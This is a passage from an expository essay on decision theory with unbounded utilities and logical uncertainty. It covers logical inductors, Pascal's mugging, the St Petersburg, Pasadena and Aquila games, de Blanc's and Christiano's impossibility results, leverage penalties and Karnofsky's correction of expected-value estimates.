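In ordinary probability theory, expectations are *linear*, meaning that the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and doubling a payoff doubles its expectation. On a given day, the threshold formula can break this rule even when the reasoner knows the number. Suppose X is 0.3. On day 4, X exceeds two of the four thresholds, so its expectation is 0.5. Twice X is 0.6, which exceeds three thresholds, so its expectation is 0.75 instead of the 1 that linearity requires.

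Garrabrant and colleagues prove that linearity of expectation holds in the limit for any logical inductor, meaning any reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. If a program can efficiently list variables Xₙ, Yₙ and Zₙ, and the theory proves that Zₙ = aₙXₙ + bₙYₙ for each n, then the gap between Eₙ(Zₙ) and aₙEₙ(Xₙ) + bₙEₙ(Yₙ) approaches 0. The theorem requires the multipliers aₙ and bₙ to stay below some fixed size, so it does not cover stakes that grow like 3↑ⁿ3. With such stakes, the error in the product could grow even as the errors in the expectations shrink.

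Another familiar rule is that the expectation of a payoff of 1 if a statement φ is true and 0 otherwise should equal the credence in φ. All the threshold statements for this payoff are equivalent to φ. A reasoner who hasn't noticed this may give them different credences, but in the long run she learns to make those credences match.

The expectation of X that a logical inductor will have on a later day is the output of a program and lies between 0 and 1, so it is a logically uncertain variable too, and the inductor can form an expectation about it today. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that today's expectation of X matches today's expectation of that later expectation, though this too holds only in the limit.

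A further theorem covers cases where she supposes something about her later opinion. In their example, she considers what a bundle of goods is worth if she will later value it at more than 70 cents. Today's answer approaches the value she expects to give the bundle in that case, so she has no reason to overrule her later opinion in advance. (The theorem replaces the sharp boundary at 70 cents with a slightly blurred one, which avoids paradoxes about sentences that refer to her own later credences.)

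### Multiplying an error by the stake

If a project will save X × B lives and B is known, the reasoner can take the expectation of X and multiply it by B. This also multiplies any error in that expectation by B.

Suppose a project will save 10^30 lives if the last digit of 3↑↑↑3 is 3, and nobody otherwise. The last digit is 7, so the correct expected value is zero lives, but a reasoner who hasn't worked this out might have a credence of 10^−6 that it is 3. That credence adds 10^−6 × 10^30 = 10^24 lives to the project's expected value, more than a hundred trillion times the Earth's population.

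Errors like this don't reliably cancel. A credence can't be less than 0, so any credence in a false claim that the project saves lives raises the total. Misplaced credence in an equally large loss of life would lower it, but the two credences would have to agree to about thirty decimal places for the errors to cancel to within one life.

The thresholds add a separate error. On day one million, even if every credence is perfect, the formula can be too high by up to one part in a million, which for B = 10^30 is also 10^24 lives. Guaranteeing an error of at most one life would take 10^30 thresholds, or 3↑↑↑3 thresholds for a stake of 3↑↑↑3 lives.

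Credences about the physical world can also be wrong, and the stake multiplies those errors in the same way. But if a one-in-a-million credence in a stranger's promise fits the evidence, about one in a million such promises should come true, so someone who accepts enough of them will occasionally be rewarded. Someone who repeatedly bets that 3↑↑↑3 ends in 3, however, will lose every time.

She could reply that the fair comparison is with many *different* mathematical claims. If she is well calibrated, about one in a million of the claims to which she assigns a credence of 10^−6 will be true. This is a good defence when she can't check the claims or choose which gambles people offer her, but a poor one here, because the proof about the last digit takes only a few lines, and anyone who knows it can keep offering her the same worthless gamble.

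### Different values for the same payoff

Logical uncertainty also produces errors that a logically omniscient reasoner never makes, however bad her evidence. Suppose one ticket saves 10^30 lives if the googolth digit of π is odd, and another saves 10^30 lives if it is false that the digit isn't odd. The tickets are worth the same. But a reasoner who hasn't noticed that the two conditions are equivalent might give the first a credence of 0.5 and the second a credence of 0.500001. The second ticket would then seem to save 10^24 more lives in expectation, so she would sacrifice 10^23 lives to exchange the first ticket for the second.

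Garrabrant and colleagues note that a trader can profit from a gap like this without knowing what the statement means. Such profits push a logical inductor's prices together over time, but the gap may remain on any given day.

Early credences can also distort expectations that depend on a supposition. The usual way to find the credence in φ supposing ψ is to divide the credence in "φ and ψ" by the credence in ψ. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner who hasn't yet learned how "and" works for these two statements. Her credence is 0.12 in "φ and ψ" but only 0.01 in ψ, so the division gives 1,200%. They cap the answer at 100%. Without the cap, an action that saves 10^30 lives only if φ is true would have an expected value of 12 × 10^30 lives supposing ψ, 12 times the most it could save.

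### Whether to keep calculating

Proving that 3↑↑↑3 ends in 7 would remove the error in an estimate of its last digit, and noticing that two tickets are equivalent would lead someone to value them equally. But thinking takes time and may cost money. I. J. Good used the term *type II rationality* for maximising expected utility after allowing for both.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this idea into a rule for choosing calculations. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that the *value of computation* is how much a calculation is expected to improve the decision, assuming the reasoner proceeds optimally afterwards, minus the value of the resources the calculation uses. When no calculation has a positive value, she stops and takes the option that looks best.

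Take Lipman's box, which holds $200 unless a certain digit of √2 is 1. With a credence of one in ten that it is, the reasoner would rather have $190 in cash. Suppose that she can find the digit in an hour. There is a 90% chance that she will then take the box and get $200, and a 10% chance that she will take the cash. Before paying for the hour, she expects

0.9 × $200 + 0.1 × $190 = $199,

which is $9 more than she would get by choosing now. If the hour costs her $5, the calculation has a value of $4 and she should do it. If it costs $20, she should take the cash. And if the cash offer were $250, the calculation would be worthless at any cost, because she would take the cash whatever the digit was.

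Subtracting the cost works only if it is the same whichever option she chooses. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (2021) makes this assumption explicit, treating the total value as the sum of the value of the result and the cost of delay. Suppose the hour is free but the cash offer falls by $5, to $185, while she works. She loses the $5 only if she takes the cash, so her expected payoff is 0.9 × $200 + 0.1 × $185 = $198.50. The delay costs her 50 cents on average.

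The $199 figure also rests on the assumption that her present valuation equals the probability-weighted average of her possible later ones. She values the box at $180 now, and she expects to value it at $200 with a probability of 0.9 and at nothing with a probability of 0.1, which also averages $180. Good proved in 1967 that when present and later expectations agree in this way, looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers expected utility. But his proof uses the standard theory, in which a reasoner already knows the result of every calculation. Pettigrew gives rules for updating credences on newly learned logical facts, a step that an equivalent proof for calculation would need. A logical inductor's present and later expectations are guaranteed to agree only in the limit, so on a particular day she may misjudge the value of an hour of calculation.

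Choosing the best sequence of calculations is itself a hard calculation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that someone who reasons well may do worse by choosing her calculations perfectly than by not choosing them at all, because she reaches the same answer with more work. Doing some of this planning can be better than either extreme. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes a common shortcut, which is to assume that she will stop right after the next calculation. This can make her give up too early. Suppose finding the digit takes two hours at $3 each, and the first hour reveals nothing by itself. Under the shortcut, that hour is worth minus $3, so she takes the cash, although spending $6 on both hours would have gained her $9.

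*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) objects that if an agent should count the time and effort of calculating, she should also count the time and effort of deciding how much to calculate, and so on without end. One way to avoid this regress is for a designer to choose in advance the whole program that performs best on a given machine. This is called *bounded optimality*, and *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* notes that it coincides with type II rationality when the program is meant for a single decision in a single situation.

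Logical induction doesn't include this planning. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a separate program could allocate the computing time and use a logical inductor to estimate which other facts are likely to be related, but they call the idea speculative.

### When another hour always seems worthwhile

Suppose a trustworthy patron promises to save 3↑↑↑↑3 lives if the reasoner correctly names the first digit of 3↑↑↑3. She gets one guess and can take as long as she likes. Her best guess is 1, with a credence of about 0.301, and she has a credence of 10^−20 that another hour of thought would reveal the digit. If it did, there is a 69.9% chance that she would change her answer. The hour therefore adds

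10^−20 × 0.699 × 3↑↑↑↑3 lives

to her expected value, which is far more than any ordinary cost. After an hour without success, she might lower her credence that the next hour will help. But that credence would have to fall to roughly one in 3↑↑↑↑3 before the rule let her stop. She would keep calculating until she died and never name a digit, so she would save nobody, although guessing at the start had a 30% chance of saving 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

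If she instead sets the credence that an hour will help to exactly 0, then under the rule she should guess at once. A difference of 10^−20 in that credence determines whether she should calculate forever or not at all, and she has no way to measure a credence that precisely.

The rule gives a more sensible answer if delay puts the same stake at risk. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that she will die during the hour, before she can answer. The expected loss from waiting is 10^−6 × 0.301 × 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, about 43 trillion times the expected gain. The stake multiplies both the loss and the gain, so it cancels, and she should guess now. But the answer depends entirely on her rough estimates of two very small probabilities, and it would be the same however much money or effort was involved.

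Cancelling doesn't help when the calculation is meant to find the size of the stake. Suppose she can stop either a threat to BB(6) people or a threat to 3↑↑↑↑3 people, and wonders whether to take a year to study six-state machines first. To value that year, she needs to know how many more lives she could expect to save by switching to the threat that turns out to be larger. That requires an expected value for BB(6), and nobody knows an upper bound on BB(6).

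### Quantities with no known bound

Garrabrant and colleagues say their definition extends easily from numbers between 0 and 1 to any bounded range. But the thresholds have to cover the whole range, so the reasoner needs to know the range's bounds.

She could try using the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on as thresholds, adding one threshold each day, and estimating the expectation as the sum of her credences that X exceeds each of them. If she knows that X is 3↑↑↑3, her credence is 1 for every threshold below that number, so her estimate is 1,000 on day 1,000 and a million on day one million. It wouldn't reach the right answer until day 3↑↑↑3.

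Raising the ceiling much faster causes the opposite error, a vast overestimate. Suppose that on day n she spaces n thresholds evenly from 0 up to a ceiling of 3↑ⁿ3. On day 10, the number 3↑↑↑3 exceeds only the threshold at 0, so the formula gives one-tenth of 3↑¹⁰3.

She could also take the expectation of 1/X, which lies between 0 and 1 for any positive whole number X. But she can't work out the expectation of X from that. If X is equally likely to be 1 or 1,000,000, the expectation of 1/X is just over a half, which corresponds to a payoff of about 2, while the expectation of X is 500,000.5.

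For some numbers, even unlimited time to think would not produce a finite expectation. Suppose the reasoner's theory is ZF. If ZF is sound, it can't prove any upper bound on BB(215), so the statements "BB(215) is greater than 1", "BB(215) is greater than 2" and so on are all consistent with ZF, even taken together. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any such list that a program can print, there is a positive number ε such that the limiting credence in every statement on the list is at least ε.

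Her limiting credence that BB(215) is greater than N is therefore at least ε for *every* N. If ε were one in a billion, the expectation of BB(215) would be at least N divided by a billion for every N, so it couldn't be finite. On the ordinary view, BB(215) is a fixed, finite number. The expectation is infinite only because her theory can't prove any upper bound on it. Spreading credences over many possible payoffs can also leave an expected value undefined. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that, under a prior similar to Solomonoff's, the expected values for a computable utility function converge only if the function is bounded.

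## Checking whether the expected value exists

BB(215) is finite, but its expectation is infinite for a reasoner whose theory can't prove an upper bound on it. Expected values can also fail to exist in much simpler cases.

Whether the expected value exists depends on two totals, one for gains and one for losses, with each payoff multiplied by its probability. If both totals are finite, the expected value is the total for gains minus the total for losses. If only the total for gains is infinite, the expected value is infinite, and if only the total for losses is infinite, it is minus infinity. If both totals are infinite, the expected value is undefined, because infinity minus infinity has no definite value.

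A gamble with finitely many outcomes, each with a finite payoff, always has an expected value. So does any gamble whose payoffs all lie between two fixed numbers.

### The St Petersburg and Pasadena games

In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 2^n dollars if the first heads comes on toss n. The chance of this is 1/2^n, so each possible value of n adds 2^n × 1/2^n = 1 dollar to the expected value. The total is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite.

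An infinite expected value is higher than any fixed sum of money, but it doesn't help compare one version of the game with another. The expected value is still infinite if we add a million dollars to every prize, or if we replace the game with a one-in-a-million chance of playing it.

Unlimited prizes don't always cause this problem. If the prize of 2^n dollars had a probability of 3/4^n instead, each term would be 3/2^n and the expected value would be $3.

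Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced a stranger game in *Vexing expectations* (2004). In their *Pasadena game*, the player wins 2^n/n dollars if the first heads comes on an odd-numbered toss, and pays that amount if it comes on an even-numbered toss. Multiplying by the probabilities gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

In this order, the running total approaches about 0.69. But the gains alone, 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, have an infinite total, and so do the losses. The result therefore depends on the order of the terms, even though every order includes each term exactly once.

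| Order of the terms | Total |
| --- | --- |
| One gain, one loss, and so on | 0.69 |
| Two gains, one loss, and so on | 1.04 |
| One gain, four losses, and so on | 0 |
| One gain, sixteen losses, and so on | −0.69 |

Reordering the terms of the sum can produce any total, including plus or minus infinity. Nover and Hájek object that reordering the payoff table doesn't change the game, so it shouldn't change the game's value.

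The *Altadena game* is the Pasadena game with a dollar added to every payoff. It is better however the coin lands, but comparing expected values can't show this because neither game has one. *Complex Expectations* (Hájek and Nover, 2008) discusses Terrence Fine's result that the standard axioms of decision theory are consistent with any finite values for the Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg games. A person can value the Pasadena game above the other two without violating the axioms. Hájek and Nover had suggested in *Perplexing expectations* that extra axioms might settle the matter.

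Any option that includes a chance of such a game has the same problem. Suppose a project saves a thousand lives but also has a one in 10^20 chance of leading to a Pasadena game with lives as the payoffs. An infinite total multiplied by 10^−20 is still infinite, so the project has no expected value.

### Adding up towers

The Pasadena game is hypothetical, but Solomonoff's prior, which gives shorter programs more probability, also leads to expected values that don't exist, even without a game or mugger.

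Suppose a program describes a world with 2↑↑k happy people, and everything in it except the number k takes c bits. As with the mugger's story, the world's prior probability is at least 2^−c / (2k²), up to a constant factor, so it adds at least

2^−c × (2↑↑k) / (2k²)

to the expected number of happy people. The table leaves out the factor 2^−c, which is the same for every k.

| k | 2↑↑k | (2↑↑k) / (2k²) |
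| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 2,048 |
| 5 | about 2 × 10^19,728 | about 4 × 10^19,726 |

A sum can have a finite value only if its terms shrink towards 0, and these terms grow without limit. A larger c only delays the growth. If c were a million bits, the factor 2^−c would divide each term by a number with about 301,000 digits, making the fifth term tiny. But 2↑↑6 has more than 10^19,727 digits, so the sixth term would still be enormous.

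The expected number of happy people is therefore infinite. Programs of similar length describe worlds with 2↑↑k miserable people, so if misery counts as a loss, the expected loss is also infinite and the expected value is undefined.

Ordinary evidence doesn't rule these worlds out. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* describes a program that contains a record of everything the reasoner has observed so far and then simulates a long happy life m↑↑↑m times. The record adds a lot of length to the program, but the same amount for every m. The draft gives these programs prior probabilities proportional to 1/m. Those can't be exactly right, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite and probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Using a code that marks its own end changes 1/m to about 1/m², and the expected value still diverges. The argument also assumes that each identical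 copy of a happy life adds the same value.

### De Blanc's theorem

Peter de Blanc showed in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that a prior that penalises long programs more heavily than Solomonoff's doesn't avoid the problem if a program can compute the penalty from the hypothesis's own code.

He treats the world as an unknown function. The reasoner puts in a whole number, gets a whole number back, and has tried only finitely many inputs so far. The theorem has three conditions:

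- Her hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results so far.
- Each of these functions has a positive probability, and there is a computable formula that takes the function's program and gives a positive lower bound on that probability. (The probabilities themselves don't have to be computable.)
- Her utility depends on the number she gets back, and its size is always at least that of some unbounded computable function.

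Under these conditions, the expected utility of trying any new input fails to converge.

The proof uses a function B that is similar to the Busy Beaver function. If all programs are numbered in a list, B(j) is the largest number that any of the first j programs returns for the new input, ignoring those that never halt. Like the Busy Beaver function, B isn't computable, and it exceeds any given computable function for infinitely many j.

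De Blanc turns each program that halts on the new input into a hypothesis that repeats the known results for the old inputs. For the new input, the hypothesis returns a number whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the program's output. The second condition gives a computable lower bound on each hypothesis's probability, so 1 divided by that bound is also computable. Because B exceeds every computable function infinitely often, infinitely many hypotheses have a utility at least as large, in absolute value, as 1 divided by their probability. Each of them adds at least 1, or at most −1, to the sum, so the sum can't converge to a finite value.

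The theorem need not apply to a prior that lowers a hypothesis's probability according to the size of its payoff. The reasoner would have to run an arbitrary program to compute that penalty from it, and the program might never halt, so the second condition fails.

Bounded utilities always give a finite expected value, so a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities under such a prior if and only if it is bounded.

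De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the theorem to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, and whose utility depends on its whole sequence of observations. If finite sequences of observations can guarantee utilities above any level, and a program can find those sequences, then every plan's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If the same is also true of utilities below any level, every plan's expected utility is undefined.

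De Blanc calls the assumption about observations perhaps the most questionable in the paper, because it is like caring about one's perception of friends and family instead of the people themselves. Without it the theorem doesn't apply, although a similar one might. He also suggests excluding some computable worlds or using a utility function that no program can compute, such as the Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence. In one prior he describes, program number i has weight 2^−i. Complexity grows only about as fast as the logarithm of i, so its expectation is finite even though complexity is unbounded. But few people would want a decision rule that rewards complexity for its own sake. De Blanc thinks the simplest solution may be a bounded utility function.

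### Not knowing what a program will print

De Blanc's reasoner doesn't know which program describes the world, but the expected-value sum uses the correct output of every program. Uncertainty about mathematics can also leave the expected value undefined, even when she knows exactly what she has been promised.

Suppose a trustworthy patron will save BB(6) lives, a number with no known upper bound. The claim "BB(6) is greater than 3↑ᵏ3" takes only about 2 log₂ k more bits to state as k grows. If the reasoner gives every such claim a credence of at least C/k² until someone refutes it, for some positive C, then the expected number of lives is at least

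C × (3↑ᵏ3) / k²

for every k, so it is infinite. A proved upper bound on BB(6) would refute all but finitely many of these claims and remove the problem. For BB(215), a reasoner who relies on ZF will never get one.

The Goldbach threat shows how misleading the result can be. Its death toll is the first counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, or zero if there is none. Suppose the reasoner is a logical inductor, and the conjecture is true but her theory can't prove it. Her credence that a counterexample exists then approaches some positive limit δ. But her theory can refute each particular candidate, so for every n, her credence that the first counterexample is n approaches 0.

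If she multiplies each possible number of deaths by its limiting credence and adds the results, the total is 0. If she adds up her limiting credences that the death toll exceeds 0, 1, 2 and so on, every term is δ, and the total is infinite. The two methods agree in ordinary probability theory, but not here, because her limiting credences in particular death tolls add up to only 1 − δ. The remaining δ is her credence that there is a counterexample, and none of it is assigned to any actual number. The first method happens to be right because the true death toll is zero, but she can't know that without knowing the conjecture is true.

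### Christiano's impossibility results

Infinite and undefined totals might seem to be a problem only for people who make decisions by adding up numbers. In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, from 2022, Paul Christiano shows that a similar conflict arises without any utility function. He starts from preferences between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and proves that they can't satisfy all of these conditions:

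- **Antisymmetry.** Nobody prefers A to B and also B to A.
- **Unbounded utilities.** There is a baseline outcome and an endless series of better ones, each "more than twice as good" as the one before. This means that an equal chance of the next outcome or the baseline is better than having the current outcome for certain.
- **Dominance.** If every prize in a lottery is replaced by a better one, the new lottery is better. This applies even if there are infinitely many prizes, and a prize can itself be a lottery.

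One lottery is enough for the proof. Suppose the baseline is saving nobody and the better outcomes are saving 1, 3, 9, 27 lives, and so on.

| Probability | Original prize | Replacement, with equal chances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | Nobody | Nobody or 1 life |
| 1/4 | 1 life | Nobody or 3 lives |
| 1/8 | 3 lives | Nobody or 9 lives |
| 1/16 | 9 lives | Nobody or 27 lives |
| … | … | … |

Every replacement is an improvement, so by Dominance the new lottery is better. But the new lottery gives a 1/4 chance of saving one life, a 1/8 chance of saving three, a 1/16 chance of saving nine, and so on, which leaves a 1/2 chance of saving nobody. The original lottery has the same probabilities, so it is better than itself, which contradicts Antisymmetry.

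Christiano's proof only rearranges probabilities, which are never negative and add up to 1, so their order makes no difference. One commenter objected that rearranging an infinite sum isn't always safe. That objection applies to the Pasadena game, which adds up payoffs, but not to this proof.

Someone might give up Dominance and treat all infinitely good lotteries as incomparable. Christiano dislikes this because such a person wouldn't care about getting an extra dollar in every possible world. He then shows that a weaker principle also fails if there are unlimited bad outcomes as well as good ones. Under this principle, a fixed outcome that is better than every prize in a lottery is better than the lottery, and one that is worse than every prize is worse than the lottery.

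Suppose a lottery gives a 1/2 chance of saving 1 life, a 1/4 chance of losing 3, a 1/8 chance of saving 9, a 1/16 chance of losing 27, and so on. The terms of the expected-value sum are

1/2 − 3/4 + 9/8 − 27/16 + 81/32 − …

If we pair the terms starting with the first, each pair has a negative total, so the whole lottery is a mixture of bad lotteries and must be worse than the baseline. But if we set the first term aside and pair the rest, the first term and every pair are positive, so the same lottery is a mixture of good lotteries and must be better than the baseline.

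Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to give up unbounded utilities, although he accepts that people can't simply choose what they care about. For anyone who keeps them, he suggests no longer using probabilities to represent uncertainty about decisions.

The proofs assume that a person has preferences over every lottery, including mixtures of infinitely many others. Nate Soares rejected this assumption, and an ultrafinitist could too. Another commenter on Christiano's post accepts unbounded utilities if extreme outcomes are unlikely enough. For example, we could allow only lotteries with finite expected values. This excludes the lottery in Christiano's first proof, and mixing finitely many allowed lotteries always gives another allowed lottery.

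This restriction is consistent, but it helps only a reasoner whose credences meet it. De Blanc's theorem shows that a prior like Solomonoff's violates it if her utilities are computable and unbounded. A stricter rule would allow only finitely many possible outcomes in each lottery. Christiano objects that even if each choice a child later faces has finitely many outcomes, there may be infinitely many choices she could face. Her parents' decisions about how to raise her would then have infinitely many possible outcomes.

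### The value of the future

Christiano's belief that our situation resembles the St Petersburg game rests on a rough guess about how likely enormous universes are. Wilkinson (2026) argues for a similar conclusion in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, using a model of how life might spread. He assumes that a life is worth the same whenever it is lived, that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total value, and that the best option is the one with the highest expected total.

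Wilkinson first considers the possibility that someone will someday play a Pasadena game with moral stakes. If this had any positive probability, none of our present options would have an expected value. He doesn't find the argument decisive, because we may know that nobody will ever play such a game.

His main argument concerns everything after some distant time, a period about which we can predict almost nothing. By then, life may exist in many separate clusters. The expansion of the universe will eventually carry some of them so far apart that no event in one can affect the others, so a single disaster is unlikely to destroy them all. Each cluster may die out or start new ones. The total value is proportional to the combined number of years that the clusters last, and the average year is equally likely to be good or bad.

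Wilkinson assumes that a cluster is at least as likely to start a new cluster as to die out. If the two are equally likely, all life eventually ends, but the expected number of cluster-years is infinite. If starting a new cluster is more likely, life may never end, which raises questions about infinite value that Wilkinson sets aside.

Exactly equal rates would be a coincidence, but uncertainty about the rates can have the same effect. If the yearly death rate exceeds the rate of new clusters by d, one cluster and its descendants last for a total of 1/d cluster-years on average. Suppose a reasoner thinks d is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.01. Values of d from 0.001 to 0.01 contribute about 230 cluster-years to her expectation. Values from 0.0001 to 0.001 are a tenth as likely, but the clusters would last about ten times as long, so this range contributes the same amount, as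 does every smaller tenfold range. Her expectation is infinite because there are infinitely many such ranges, as in the St Petersburg game.

Wilkinson simplifies his model to the *Aquila game*. For very large values, the probability density of a total value v is proportional to 1/v^1.5. Multiplying by v gives 1/√v, and the integral of this grows without limit as v increases. Because bad futures are as likely as good ones, the expected gains and expected losses are both infinite, so the expected value is undefined.

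A good future may well be more likely than a bad one, but that doesn't make either total finite. Some physical disaster might also be able to destroy every cluster at once, but Wilkinson replies that we can't be certain such disasters are possible, and any positive credence in the Aquila game is enough for the argument. Similarly, someone who thinks life can't keep spreading forever escapes the argument only if she is certain of this. If Wilkinson is right, expected value can't rank saving a child's life above doing nothing, or even count two identical options as equally good.

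### Trimming both ends

One response is to give very large gains and losses less weight. Wilkinson wants to avoid this. He shows that a rule called *Invariant Value Theory* can evaluate the Aquila game and agrees with expected value whenever the expected value exists.

To apply the rule, the reasoner orders an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, sets the values in the worst 1% and the best 1% of the probability to 0, and takes the average over all outcomes. The reasoner then repeats this with 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the results approach a limit, that limit is the option's value. In the Aquila game, each good outcome is balanced by an equally bad one at every stage, so the limit is 0. If the reasoner can also save a life for certain, the limit rises by the value of that life.

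The limit is infinite if good futures are more likely than bad ones, so Wilkinson extends the rule to compare two options directly. The extended rule subtracts one option's worst outcome from the other's, the median from the median, and so on, then trims the ends and takes the limit. It can therefore rank an option that makes good futures slightly more likely above one that doesn't.

But if good futures are already more likely than bad ones, even a tiny increase in their probability is worth more than any finite benefit today. In the Aquila game, the best remaining outcomes become about a hundred times better each time the trimmed part shrinks tenfold. The difference between the two options therefore grows about tenfold at each step and eventually exceeds any fixed number of lives saved now. Wilkinson admits this may be counterintuitive, but suspects that any faithful extension of expected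 value theory would have the same result.

The rule also violates *Independence*, the principle that if A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B when the alternative is the same. Trimming both ends equally may seem arbitrary, since trimming one end faster could give a different limit. Wilkinson replies that equal trimming is the only kind that always values a symmetric gamble at its centre.

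He also accepts that more complicated models of the future might defeat the rule. The rule already fails for a payoff of BB(215) lives if a reasoner uses her limiting credences in ZF. Those credences put a fixed share of probability above every whole number, so once the trimmed part is smaller than that share, the average over the rest is still infinite.

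## Setting the probability of an enormous payoff

Wilkinson's trimming rule changes how a reasoner evaluates a gamble but not the probabilities. Other proposals keep the ordinary expected-value sum and give enormous payoffs a lower probability. This works only if the probability falls at least as fast as the payoff grows, which it doesn't under Solomonoff's prior.

### The chance of deciding everyone's fate

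The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the probability of being in a position to affect N people should be inversely proportional to N. Yudkowsky (2013) calls this a *leverage penalty* in *Pascal's Muggle* and supports it with a counting argument.

Suppose that at most 10 people can be responsible for any event, and that at most 10 events can settle a person's fate. In a world of A people, there are then at most 100A cases of one person settling another's fate. Anyone who settles the fates of N people accounts for N of these cases, so at most 100A/N people can do so. The chance that a randomly chosen person is one of them is at most 100/N.

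Multiplying this probability by N lives gives an expected value of at most 100 lives, however large N is. N cancels, so the reasoner never has to evaluate it, whether it is 3↑↑↑3 or BB(6).

The leverage penalty isn't enough by itself. Suppose a reasoner gives a credence of exactly 1/N to a stranger's promise to save N people for five dollars. Paying him then saves one life in expectation. If she bargains him down to N/500 people for a penny, her credence rises to 500/N, and paying still saves one life in expectation. Worse, promises to save N people, N + 1 people, N + 2 people and so on each add one life to her expected total, so the total is infinite. Yudkowsky solves this by combining the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complexity. A hypothesis of complexity K then adds at most about 100 × 2^−K lives. The weights 2^−K add up to no more than 1, so the total is at most about 100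 lives.

The counting argument treats the reasoner as a random draw from everyone who exists. Yudkowsky justifies it by arguing that if 3↑↑↑3 people existed, nearly all of those who believed they could save 3↑↑↑3 others would be hallucinating. He also gives a version that counts events instead of people, which would cover a threat to give one victim 3↑↑↑3 years of pain, because those years contain at least 3↑↑↑3 events.

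The main objection to the penalty is that no evidence could ever persuade someone who accepts it, but this isn't a problem for stakes the size of the visible universe. *Pascal's Muggle* supposes that about 10^11 people have lived so far and that the galaxies within reach could support 10^80 centuries of life. The prior probability of being among the few who decide whether that happens is then about 10^−68. Overcoming that prior takes 226 bits of evidence. Watching 226 coin tosses provides that much, and looking around a room provides far more.

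In Yudkowsky's story, however, the mugger offers to save a googolplex lives, or 10^(10^100), and the reasoner doesn't believe him even after he tears open the sky to show that he has the power. Yudkowsky puts the strongest evidence that a human brain could take in over a century at odds of no more than 10^(10^26) to 1, which hardly changes a prior of one in a googolplex. By the same reasoning, a physicist would have to reject a simple theory of dark energy that fitted every observation if it implied that our descendants could create a googolplex people.

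Yudkowsky answers that the evidence can change what the reasoner does even if it hardly changes what she believes. Suppose the sky is a billion times more likely to open if the mugger is honest than if he is lying. If it opens, her credence that he is honest rises from 1/N to 10^9/N, which is still negligible, but the expected number of lives saved rises from one to a billion, so she pays. She would do the same if he had promised to save 3↑↑↑4 people, because the expected number of lives saved depends on the strength of the evidence and not on how many he promises to save.

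Yudkowsky found this reasoning "a bit suspicious", because the reasoner pays while remaining practically certain that the money will do no good. He would prefer to conclude that his prior had been wrong. A logically omniscient reasoner could never discover this, but a person can make mistakes in working out what her assumptions imply. For example, she might give a theorem a credence of 50% until someone shows her a lemma that probably follows from the axioms and clearly implies the theorem. She might then give a credence of 90% that both the lemma and the theorem are true, and 91% that the theorem is true. She has learned that 50% was a poor estimate without making any new observation.

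The mugger can reply that his target should already take his promise seriously. Suppose she thinks there is a one in a billion chance that the sky will open, and knows that if it did, she would give his promise a credence of one in a million. Her credence today should then be at least the product of the two, 10^−15, which is more than enough for 3↑↑↑3 lives to dominate her decision. Yudkowsky answers that he has to see the evidence, not just imagine it, and he admits that this is incoherent. A limited reasoner may well set her credence below that product by accident, but here she would be doing it knowingly.

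### Correcting an estimate for its own error

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed correcting the estimated value of an action directly. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) introduces his method with restaurant reviews. If a new restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one has 200 averaging 4.75, most people would trust the older one's rating more. A beer-rating website adjusted for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews at its overall average of 3.66. Under that formula, the new restaurant scores 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

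For actions, Karnofsky uses a prior based on life experience. He chooses units in which this prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates that an action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X. To combine the two, he averages 0 and X, weighting each by one divided by the square of its standard deviation:

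(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (1 + X²).

The table compares this with a flat discount, which assumes that the estimate has a 99.99% chance of being worthless and is otherwise correct.

| Estimate X | Karnofsky's corrected value | Value after the flat discount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 100 |

A big enough claim always overcomes the flat discount, even though the discount looks cautious. In Karnofsky's model, bigger claims count for less, so a threat to harm 100 people should carry less weight than a threat to harm one, and a threat to harm 3↑↑↑3 people should carry almost none.

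This result depends on the error growing with the size of the claim. If the error had a standard deviation of 10 for every claim, the corrected value would be X/101, and a large enough threat would dominate again.

When the error is as large as the estimate, an estimate of X is only about 1.65 times as likely if the true value is X as it is if the true value is 0. The estimate is therefore very weak evidence, and the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. A normal prior gives values above 1,000 a probability of roughly one in 10^217,000, while the leverage penalty is only about one in a thousand.

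Suppose the prior is still symmetric around 0 but has heavier tails, meaning that extreme values are more probable. If its density is proportional to 1/(1 + v²), where v is the true value, the corrected value levels off at about 0.95 as X grows. If the density falls faster than 1/v² for large v, the corrected value still shrinks towards 0. But if it falls like 1/v^1.5, as in the Aquila game, the corrected value grows in proportion to √X, so a claim a million times larger is worth a thousand times more. Solomonoff's prior has even heavier tails.

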